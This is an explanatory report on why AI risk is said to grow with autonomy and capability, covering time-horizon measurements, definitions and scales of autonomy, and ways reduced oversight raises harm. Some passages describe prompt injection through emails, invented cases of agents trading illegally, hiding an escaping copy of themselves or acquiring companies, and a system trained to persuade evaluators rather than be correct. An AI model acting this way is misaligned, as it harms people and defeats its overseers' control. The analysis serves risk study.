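# Why AI risk grows with autonomy and capability, and whether AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution

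## The argument and the terms it uses

Research on AI risk deals with the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause, whether through their own faults or in the hands of people who mean harm. A good deal of it rests on one line of reasoning. The less people take part in what a system does, and the more the system can do, the more damage it can cause. AI may also come to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, the shift to steam power and factories that began in eighteenth-century Britain. An accident or a malicious use could then be a disaster. Writers often put all this in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it contains. Written out, there are five:

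1. Other things equal, the expected harm from an AI system grows as it acts with less human involvement and as it can do more.
2. Developers and users will give AI systems more of both.
3. Such systems could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
4. An accident with systems of that reach, or misuse of them, could be disastrous and hard to reverse.
5. So precautions should be in place beforehand.

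"Other things equal" matters in premise 1 because other things often aren't equal. For example, a more capable system may also make fewer mistakes. Premise 2 is a forecast of what people and companies will do. Premise 5 is really the conclusion, but it depends on a further assumption that people can design useful precautions for systems nobody has built yet.

Premise 3 does not entail premise 4, because how much a technology changes society is different from how much damage one failure can do. Electricity changed how nearly everyone lives, yet a faulty wire burns down one house. (A failure of the whole grid does far more harm, but that is because of how engineers connected the wires.) A society can change radically through millions of small uses of a technology, none of which could hurt more than a few people. Conversely, a system that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen could contribute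 to a catastrophe and leave the economy organised much as before. Getting from premise 3 to premise 4 requires a further assumption, such as that thousands of copies of a system share a fault and fail together, or that the damage spreads faster than anyone can stop it.

### Where the argument comes from

People have worried for decades about machines beyond human control, but the comparison with the Industrial Revolution used here goes back to two 2016 posts by Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was about to make AI risk a major priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought it a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented,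 since two had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He acknowledged that he could document little of this because his view rested largely on private conversations, and he did not expect to convince many readers.

That post covers only premise 3. Karnofsky wrote that it did not discuss the risks of AI or ways to reduce them. He left the case for spending money on them to the companion post, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, in which he counted AI research among the most "potentially world-changing areas of science". So Karnofsky knew from the start that showing AI could cause a large change did not establish that it posed a large danger.

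Two official assessments from 2026 make parts of the argument. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, records gains in "autonomous operation", which are relevant to premise 2. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. On premise 5, the report is more even-handed than the argument needs. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. It recommends no specific policy.

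The second assessment comes from a panel of 40 scientists and experts. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". This comes close to premise 4 and covers both accident and misuse, but it is a weaker claim because it does not address how probable the harm is. The panel leans further towards early action on premise 5, warning that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to use it. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the agreement between the two bodies is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

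Outside such bodies, the tone had become much sharper by November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine treats that timeline as an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom expect the worst risks to be some years away, and adds that many of their premises are still disputed.

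### The terms, in the case of an email assistant

Two assistants are built on the same AI model. The first drafts a reply to an email and waits for its owner to send it. The second reads the inbox, looks things up, writes the reply and sends it. If both confuse two colleagues called Maria and attach a confidential salary list to a message for the wrong one, the first assistant's owner has a chance to notice before sending it, but the second's owner finds out only after it has been sent.

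The second assistant is an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world. Its goal is to answer the emails in an inbox, and its tools are the calendar, the file store and the mail server. The first assistant only produces text, and a person has to approve it before anything happens. Many arrangements lie between the two, and researchers have proposed scales of autonomy to rank them.

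*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm in premise 1. If one email in a thousand causes a loss of $5,000, the expected harm is $5 per email. A known weakness of multiplying is that it treats a small chance of irreversible harm like a larger chance of harm that people can repair. This matters for premise 4, which concerns irreversible harm.

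Two further terms split the probability into parts. The *hazard rate* is the probability that a harmful event happens at a given step, if the run has not already ended. *Exposure* is the number of steps, runs or copies in which a failure could occur. If each sent email is a step and the hazard rate is one in a thousand, an assistant that sends ten emails a day will do some damage about once every hundred days. If a company gives the same assistant to a thousand employees, it should expect ten damaging emails a day, even though the hazard rate is unchanged. Letting the assistant send emails without its owner's approval can raise both the hazard rate and exposure. More errors become harmful events because nobody catches them, and the assistant sends more emails because it no longer waits for its owner. Greater capability mostly increases severity. For example, an assistant that can also pay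 invoices can lose money as well as embarrass people.

An *accident* is harm that nobody who built or used the system intended, such as the email to the wrong Maria. *Misuse* is harm that someone intends and uses the system to cause, as when a fraudster has the assistant send ten thousand false invoices. If a stranger hides instructions in an incoming email that cause the assistant to forward the salary list, that is also misuse, because the stranger intended the harm and used the system to do it, even though the owner will experience it as an accident. The difference matters in practice because an approval step guards mainly against accidents, since a fraudster would approve every false invoice.

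### How far independent operation has come

The most widely used measure for premise 2 comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks.

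*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's values for most of the models below, with GPT-4's 3.5 minutes rounded up to 4.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
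| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart since May 2026 | "at least 16 hours" |

The horizon grew roughly 270-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, in about three years. The 2025 paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth may have sped up in 2024. Later accounts put the doubling time at about four months.

The sixteen hours in the last row measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. They do not mean that AI can now work alone for sixteen hours, as METR explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than a person. In this report's terms, the horizon measures capability. It bears on autonomy only indirectly, because people have little reason to hand over a long piece of work without checking it halfway if the system cannot finish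 it.

The highest figures in the table are also uncertain. On 8 May 2026, the day Claude Mythos Preview went on the chart, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to measure its limits, and it was running out of them. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval, as Lee points out, ran from 5 to 66 hours. "At least 16 hours" is best read as a lower bound from a test that had become too easy.

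In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus considers a 50% success rate far too low a bar to show anything about reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Bengio and colleagues write that agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, which is close to the 80% figure. For someone deciding whether to remove the "send" button, even 80% is a poor record. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

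The tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences from real work that METR concedes. One of these, that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes, bears directly on premise 1. An agent that can try again after an error may score well and still be a bad choice for work in which the first error causes harm.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post with published code, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If this result holds up, the growth rate of the horizons is better established than their length.

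On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on what public models can do in AI research. METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to the test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

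Figures from inside the AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That would put the 50% point at around two or three hours, well below sixteen. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that the 80% point is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even if they were divided by ten to allow for this, the benchmark figures would be three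 or four times too high.

Low reliability has not stopped OpenAI's staff from handing more and more of their work to agents, which failed at over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when left to themselves. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, and the company stresses that people remain central to the work.

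## What it means for an AI system to be autonomous

*Autonomy* is the degree to which an AI system acts without a human directing, approving or correcting its steps. *Capability* is what the system can accomplish if people let it try. An email assistant that sends its own replies has more autonomy than one that waits for its owner to press "send", but if both run on the same model, their capability is much the same. A system can also work independently without working well. OpenAI's researchers, for example, keep giving work to agents that fail at much of it.

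An AI system's permission to act alone is separate from its capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil compare AI agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need a manager's approval first. They rate each system separately on what it can do and on how much the company allows it to do unsupervised. Capability limits how much permission a system can have but doesn't determine it, so a company may supervise a very able agent closely and let a simple one run freely within narrow limits. Permission also differs from what a system actually does, just as an employee allowed to sign contracts alone might still ask the manager, and another might sign without permission.

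Philosophers usually use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean deciding one's own goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to the Greek for giving oneself the law. It adopts Zeigler's three-level scale from 1990, which reserves the top level for systems that develop their own objectives. Neither email assistant comes close to that. But a system can choose its own goals and still depend on people to act. For example, an assistant could propose its own projects every morning and then wait for its owner to approve each step. A system can also work without people on a goal that someone else gave it, as a payroll program can for years. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates goal complexity separately from autonomy and puts self-generated goals at the top of the goal complexity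 scale.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it. A self-driving car isn't autonomous in this sense if its owner picks the destination and can override the trip. The test is clear and may suit lawyers, but it is a poor guide to risk because people can keep authority they never use.

### Agency

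Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone telling it how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
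- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as though someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, picks out the relevant papers, reads them, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It finds and selects the papers and compiles the review itself, so the researcher no longer decides which papers are relevant and may not be able to. Underspecification and planning have increased a lot. Directness of impact has increased less than it might seem, since the review has little effect until somebody reads it.

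Chan and colleagues consider directness of impact the closest of the four to autonomy, though they think autonomy overlaps with the other three as well. They illustrate the difference with factory robots, many of which run for long periods without an operator. They write that such robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product. That seems too strong by their own account. If agency comes in degrees, a welding robot has some, since it acts directly on steel and towards a measurable objective. It would be more accurate to say that a robot repeating one weld all night has a lot of autonomy, because it works alone, but little agency, because it decides almost nothing.

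Autonomy and agency can also vary separately in software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent with high autonomy and low agency: its only tool is a calculator, and it processes sums all day in the background without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user what to do next has more agency and less autonomy.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as part of agency, because whether people can undo an action depends on the tool and not on who approved it. The owner who approves emailing the salary list to the wrong Maria still can't get it back. Zheng and colleagues instead build reversibility into their levels of permission. At their middle level, an agent may act if a person approves the action, if someone can reverse it, or if someone can limit the damage. This is practical for a company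 deciding what to allow, but the level doesn't show whether supervision or reversibility is keeping people safe.

### Two scales that disagree

Engineers have ranked machines by degree of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Two recent scales for AI agents each have five levels but measure different things.

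Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank a system by what the AI model controls in the program around it. An email program could stand at any of their levels:

| Level | What the model controls | In an email program |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The program displays the model's summary of a message |
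| Router | Which path the program takes | The model sorts messages into orders and complaints |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model looks up a date in the calendar |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | The model works through the inbox until it has dealt with every message |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model writes and runs a program to extract figures from attachments |

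They argue that risk to people rises with the level, and that nobody should build systems at the top one.

Feng and colleagues rank an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they say developers can choose it separately from capability. To show this, they keep an agent's model and tools fixed and ask it at every level to help explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, they plan the research and the agent suggests search queries. When the user is an approver, the agent picks the datasets itself and interrupts when it needs something like a password. When the user is an observer, they receive a finished report and can only read the logs or switch the agent off while it works.

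| User's role | What the user does | Systems placed there in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | Microsoft Copilot |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but cannot take over directly | GitHub Copilot Agent |
| Approver | Resolves blockages and approves consequential actions | Devin, SWE-agent |
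| Observer | Monitors the logs and has an emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Mitchell and colleagues' scale and Feng and colleagues' scale can rate the same system very differently. For example, a coding assistant might write a repair for a faulty program and run it, while the programmer plans the work, asks for each piece and approves every command before it runs. The assistant is a fully autonomous agent on the first scale because the model creates and executes new code, but it is at the lowest level on the second because the programmer is an operator. If the programmer changes a setting so that the assistant plans the repair itself and needs approval only to delete files, the programmer becomes an approver. This moves the assistant up three levels on the second scale but doesn't change its place on the first. The scales can also disagree in the opposite direction. An email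 sorter that nobody has looked at for a year is only a router on the first scale, even though its user does no more than an observer on the second.

Mitchell and colleagues have a partial answer. Their text defines full autonomy more narrowly than their table does, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A programmer's veto might count as such a constraint, and then the closely supervised assistant would no longer be at the top level. But the level would then depend on the people around the program, so nobody could determine it from the code alone.

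Researchers disagree even about whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, states that none are in operation yet. A year earlier, Feng and colleagues had placed two research systems at the top level of their scale, and Mitchell and colleagues' table would also classify every coding tool that runs the code it writes as fully autonomous.

Mitchell and colleagues' scale is closer to a ranking of agency, because it concerns how much the software decides. The user's role is a better guide to autonomy in the sense used here, with two corrections. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent that got approval from a second agent at every step would count as barely autonomous even if no human was involved. They also rate an agent's design, and people may not use the agent as its designers planned.

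The test for autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose has a related problem. It mixes autonomy with capability, which they set out to separate. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent can fail the unaided round because its designers made it wait for approval or because the tasks are too hard for it, and either failure lowers its autonomy level.

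### Hard cases

A thermostat turns the heating on and off for years without anyone's approval. Adewumi and colleagues describe it as the usual example of a simple reflex agent, one that only follows fixed rules. Some definitions would not count it as autonomous. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) summarises Kaber's definition, which requires viability, independence and self-governance, and it's hard to see how a thermostat governs itself. On the definition used here, a thermostat is highly autonomous within a tiny job, which shows that autonomy alone does not make a system dangerous.

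Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with a system that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The executing system acts autonomously even if programmers wrote every one of its rules. Human correction reduces a system's autonomy only if it can come before the harm. If a compliance officer reads the log each evening, the day's trades have already gone through, and the officer can only stop them from being repeated. The same evening check would give much closer control over a program that decides on Monday what to buy on Friday.

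A chatbot whose advice people always follow may be autonomous even though a human carries out every action. Chan and colleagues would rate its directness of impact very low. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who rate *efficacy*, a system's power to affect its surroundings, give a system with comprehensive influence exerted through people a higher rating than one that can act on the physical world directly but only in limited ways. Whether the chatbot is autonomous depends on why people follow its advice. People who weigh each piece of advice and happen to agree are still directing events, while those who would follow any advice are not. The difference may not be visible until the chatbot gives bad advice.

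By the same test, an agent whose reviewer approves everything unread is as autonomous as one that never asks, because the reviewer would not stop a harmful step. Feng and colleagues worry about this "meaningless rubber stamping" when users become approvers. Under the definition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, the agent is less autonomous than one that never asks, because the reviewer still has the authority to refuse. Feng and colleagues also say that if an agent needs only a simple approval to earn money on its own, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no approval.

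An agent that may take any action inside a sealed computer without approval is highly autonomous. The seal restricts the agent's *action space*, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as everything it can reach through its tools, permissions and connections. Feng and colleagues think that careful work on agents that operate without user involvement may be justified in such a setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and would accept full autonomy only if the system's effects are wholly contained, its behaviour is robustly aligned with what people want and its capabilities are significantly limited. Their caution makes sense because the seal could fail, and nobody would then be in place to approve what the agent does next.

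### Between misuse and autonomous harm

As a system chooses more of its own steps, its users intend less of what it does, and it becomes harder to tell an accident from misuse. Four imaginary cases show how gradual this change is.

An investment firm tells a model to make money and gives it access to the market and the firm's data, including customers' orders. The model finds a way to profit by buying just before the customers do, which is illegal. Nobody told it to do this, and the person who reviews the trades sees nothing obviously wrong. This looks like ordinary negligence by the firm.

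Suppose a gang asks an agent to plan the kidnapping of an official and keep the plan secret. The agent tests the plan by having unsuspecting drivers take a stranger to a locked room. The gang then decides the plan is too risky and wipes the computer without learning about the stranger. The harm to the stranger is an accident in the course of misuse, because the gang wanted to kidnap the official and no one else. The same initiative might have seemed very helpful if the gang had asked the agent to plan a surprise party.

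In a third case, testers at an AI company ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself, to see whether it can. It hides a working copy, which later gets out onto the internet. The model has done what the testers asked, though they don't want it to succeed outside the test.

Finally, a system's builders tell it to choose its own goals. It earns money, sends them fewer and fewer questions, and gradually buys other companies, while they receive the dividends. Of these systems, this one most plausibly directs itself, even though it is doing exactly what its builders asked.

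A human instruction led to the harm in all four cases, and there is no obvious point where human wrongdoing ends and an AI system acting on its own begins. The question "Was it misuse, or did the AI do it?" may therefore have no single answer. It is more useful to ask which harms somebody intended and who could have prevented the others. Because the cases are invented, they can't show how often misuse and autonomous action mix in this way. Clear cases of misuse still differ from clear cases of an AI acting on its own, even though the boundary between them is gradual.

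### Who answers for an agent

Calling software an "agent" may seem to give its makers an excuse to blame the software for what it does. Some critics go further and describe AI agency as a myth that hides the people who build these systems and the work that goes into them.

Chan and colleagues share the concern about responsibility but argue that treating an AI system as an agent doesn't excuse the people behind it. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is plainly an agent. Companies and developers can likewise be held responsible for their software. Chan and colleagues also call for attention to the pressures on developers, such as economic incentives and company culture. They add that people who think AI agency is impossible will never notice when they are giving up their own agency.

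This is a convincing account of who ought to answer for harm, but whether people will actually shift the blame is an empirical question. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about 160 people in Britain and the United States to assign blame in a story where an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings changed little more when the AI chose the goal as well.

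So blame does move from the user to the system, but this may be fair, because a user who asks for money has done less wrong than one who orders a crime. The objection is mainly about makers, and the results about them are more reassuring. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the outcome, which lowered their ratings for the user but not for the AI. The experiments varied what the system did, not what people called it, so they can't show whether the word "agent" itself affects blame.

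### The working definition

From here on, autonomy means the degree to which a system acts without a human directing, approving or correcting its steps. Approval by another AI system does not reduce autonomy. Human approval reduces it to the extent that the person would stop a harmful step, and human correction does so to the extent that it comes in time. A system can be fully autonomous in this sense and still pursue a goal that someone else gave it.

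Autonomy is therefore a property of a system in a particular use. Two companies can run the same agent at very different levels of autonomy, and at one of them the level may rise because the reviewer has stopped reading the agent's work, even though nobody decided to raise it.

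## How less human involvement raises the chance of harm

Less human involvement is dangerous mainly because more of an AI agent's errors do damage, and because people find out about them later and can do less to fix them. A lack of supervision doesn't in itself cause the agent to make more errors. Less involvement can lead to harm in at least six ways, some of which engineers knew about long before there were AI agents.

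### Lost checkpoints

If an agent gets each step of a task wrong 1% of the time, it will make at least one error in 63% of 100-step tasks. Its chance of getting all 100 steps right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If a person reviews every step and catches 90% of the errors, an error gets through at only one step in a thousand. The chance of any error getting through in the whole task falls to about 10%. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lowers it only to about 39%, so the value of a checkpoint depends heavily on how good the reviewer is at catching errors.

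This arithmetic assumes, not quite accurately, that errors are independent, that the agent never corrects its own errors, and that the reviewer is equally likely to spot any error. Coding agents often test their work and repair what fails, which has the same effect as a second reviewer. But an agent that misreads its instructions on the third step may make 97 more choices that are wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who sees them one at a time may find each reasonable.

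Real reviewers can also do much worse than 50%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. A reviewer with that rejection rate would lower the 63% in the example to 58%.

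The testers may have been less careful than usual, since they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automated check. The company reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Careless reviewing could explain that rate, but so could careful reviewing, because most of the commands are harmless.

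### Speed

A checkpoint is useful only if the person can act before the harm happens. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener accepted that people can in principle criticise and correct any machine, but warned that their criticism may come long after it would be useful. This can happen whenever a machine works faster than its operators can follow, even if it isn't more intelligent than they are.

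Wiener also saw that operators need both a way to stop a machine and the information to know when to stop it. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient can't stand up because the brain doesn't receive signals about the body's position. Similarly, a working off switch is little help to operators who don't know they need to use it.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost a lot of money this way on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, describes what happened. Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held code that the firm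 had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after it had filled the customers' requests, because an earlier change had disconnected the code that counted completed trades. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC concluded that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

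Speed was only part of the problem, since 45 minutes is long enough to disconnect a server. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, starting an hour and a half before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from, and the firm stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause. This failure closely resembled Wiener's ataxia. Knight's program only followed fixed rules, so an AI agent that acts at the same speed for reasons nobody wrote down could be even harder to diagnose.

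### Instructions that leave something out

People rarely say everything they want. Someone who tells an email assistant to clear the inbox by Friday probably doesn't want it to delete every message, but hasn't said so. If the two work through the inbox together, the user will correct the assistant the first time this comes up, perhaps without noticing that the instruction was incomplete. An assistant working alone doesn't get that correction and may delete messages the user wanted to keep.

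Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does what its owner asked, and the harm builds slowly, but the owner doesn't look until it is too late. An incomplete instruction does far less damage when somebody can still interrupt the machine. Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

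Longer instructions can only partly solve this. Chan and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for leaving a system to work out how to reach a goal. Underspecification also makes an agent useful, because one that needed every step spelled out would save little time. They compare it to economists' account of delegation, in which one person hands work to another who has different information and incentives. Employers face this problem with people too, but a human assistant usually knows without being told that the boss wants to keep her emails.

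Human approval doesn't always fill the gap either. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on an AI system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. The evaluators' approval was an imperfect measure of what they wanted. A person reviewing an AI system's work can supply a missing instruction only if they can tell whether the work is actually good.

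### Wider permissions

An agent that works alone needs its permissions in advance. An assistant doesn't need access to the mail server if its owner sends every email personally, but one that deals with whatever arrives overnight needs standing access to the mailbox and the file store, and perhaps to the company's bank account. It may rarely use most of this access, but any error it makes can affect everything it has access to.

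Bengio and colleagues list three features of a system's surroundings that affect how likely and how severe a loss of control would be: its permissions, its access to resources such as the internet, and how critical the systems it interacts with are. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to set up new machines for itself, whereas a customer service chatbot could not.

People also give AI agents wider permissions because permission requests annoy them. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these requests.

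Broad permissions also help attackers. In an attack called *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. If the agent follows them, the attacker can use any permission the owner has granted it. When no person is supervising, nobody is there to question an action such as sending the salary list to an unknown address.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 attacks, each tried ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded when the model had full access, and about 6% succeeded in a mode that reviews its actions automatically. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded with Anthropic's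 automated check on.

GPT-5.6 Sol had more than three times as many successful attacks under the wider permissions. However, results differed more between the two companies' models than between permission modes, so wide permissions are much more dangerous in an agent that is easy to fool. The comparison between companies should be treated with some caution because Anthropic paid for the test. The test also left out the safeguards that both companies build into their own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review.

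### Supervisors who lose attention and skill

Companies often respond to these problems by having somebody watch the system and take over if it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this can fail. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators with the rest, which usually includes dealing with emergencies, the hardest part of the job.

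Operators find it difficult even to keep watching. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system stops working.

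People also lose skills they don't use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring a plant may handle the controls like a beginner when they have to take over. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the job takes more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Programmers who review code instead of writing it could lose their skills in the same way.

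Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies to AI agents almost word for word. A company installs a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better and faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". At most, the operator can judge whether the results seem acceptable.

In Anthropic's experiment, attention faded over a single session. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They had too much to look at, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had too little. Claude Code users push back more on bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of this difference must be a matter of taste, since people can dislike a plan that isn't dangerous,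 but it suggests that a few well-chosen checkpoints may get more attention than hundreds of small ones.

### Copies that fail alike

If a thousand clerks each have a 1% chance of mishandling an invoice on a given day, they will make about ten mistakes a day in total, and it is very unlikely that they will all make the same mistake on the same morning. A thousand copies of one AI model might, if an unusual invoice format triggers a fault they all share. If the chance of this is 1% a day, the average is still ten mistakes a day, but there are a thousand mistakes on about one day in a hundred and none on the rest.

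The expected number of errors is the same, but the risk may be higher. A thousand wrong payments at once could ruin a company that can easily correct ten a day, particularly if each payment is large. Replacing many people with many copies of one system therefore makes rare, very large failures more likely, even if the system is as accurate as the people were. This risk is partly offset because the developer has to correct a shared fault only once, while a manager would have to retrain every clerk.

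Shared faults also weaken any check that relies on a second reviewer. A copy of a model may miss the same errors as the copy whose work it reviews. The 90% reviewer in the checkpoint example is valuable only because they tend to miss different errors from the agent.

### How the chance builds up over a run

The checkpoint arithmetic treats a task as a fixed number of steps. In practice, agents stop when they have finished, and they may also give up or keep trying. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, represents this with a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something happens. On each attempt, one of five things happens:

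- The agent completes the task within the limits its operator has set (probability *s*).
- It stops safely, by reporting that it can't do the task or by asking a person for help (*g*).
- It does something outside those limits that takes effect (*e*).
- A monitor ends the run (*d*).
- None of these happens, and the agent tries again.

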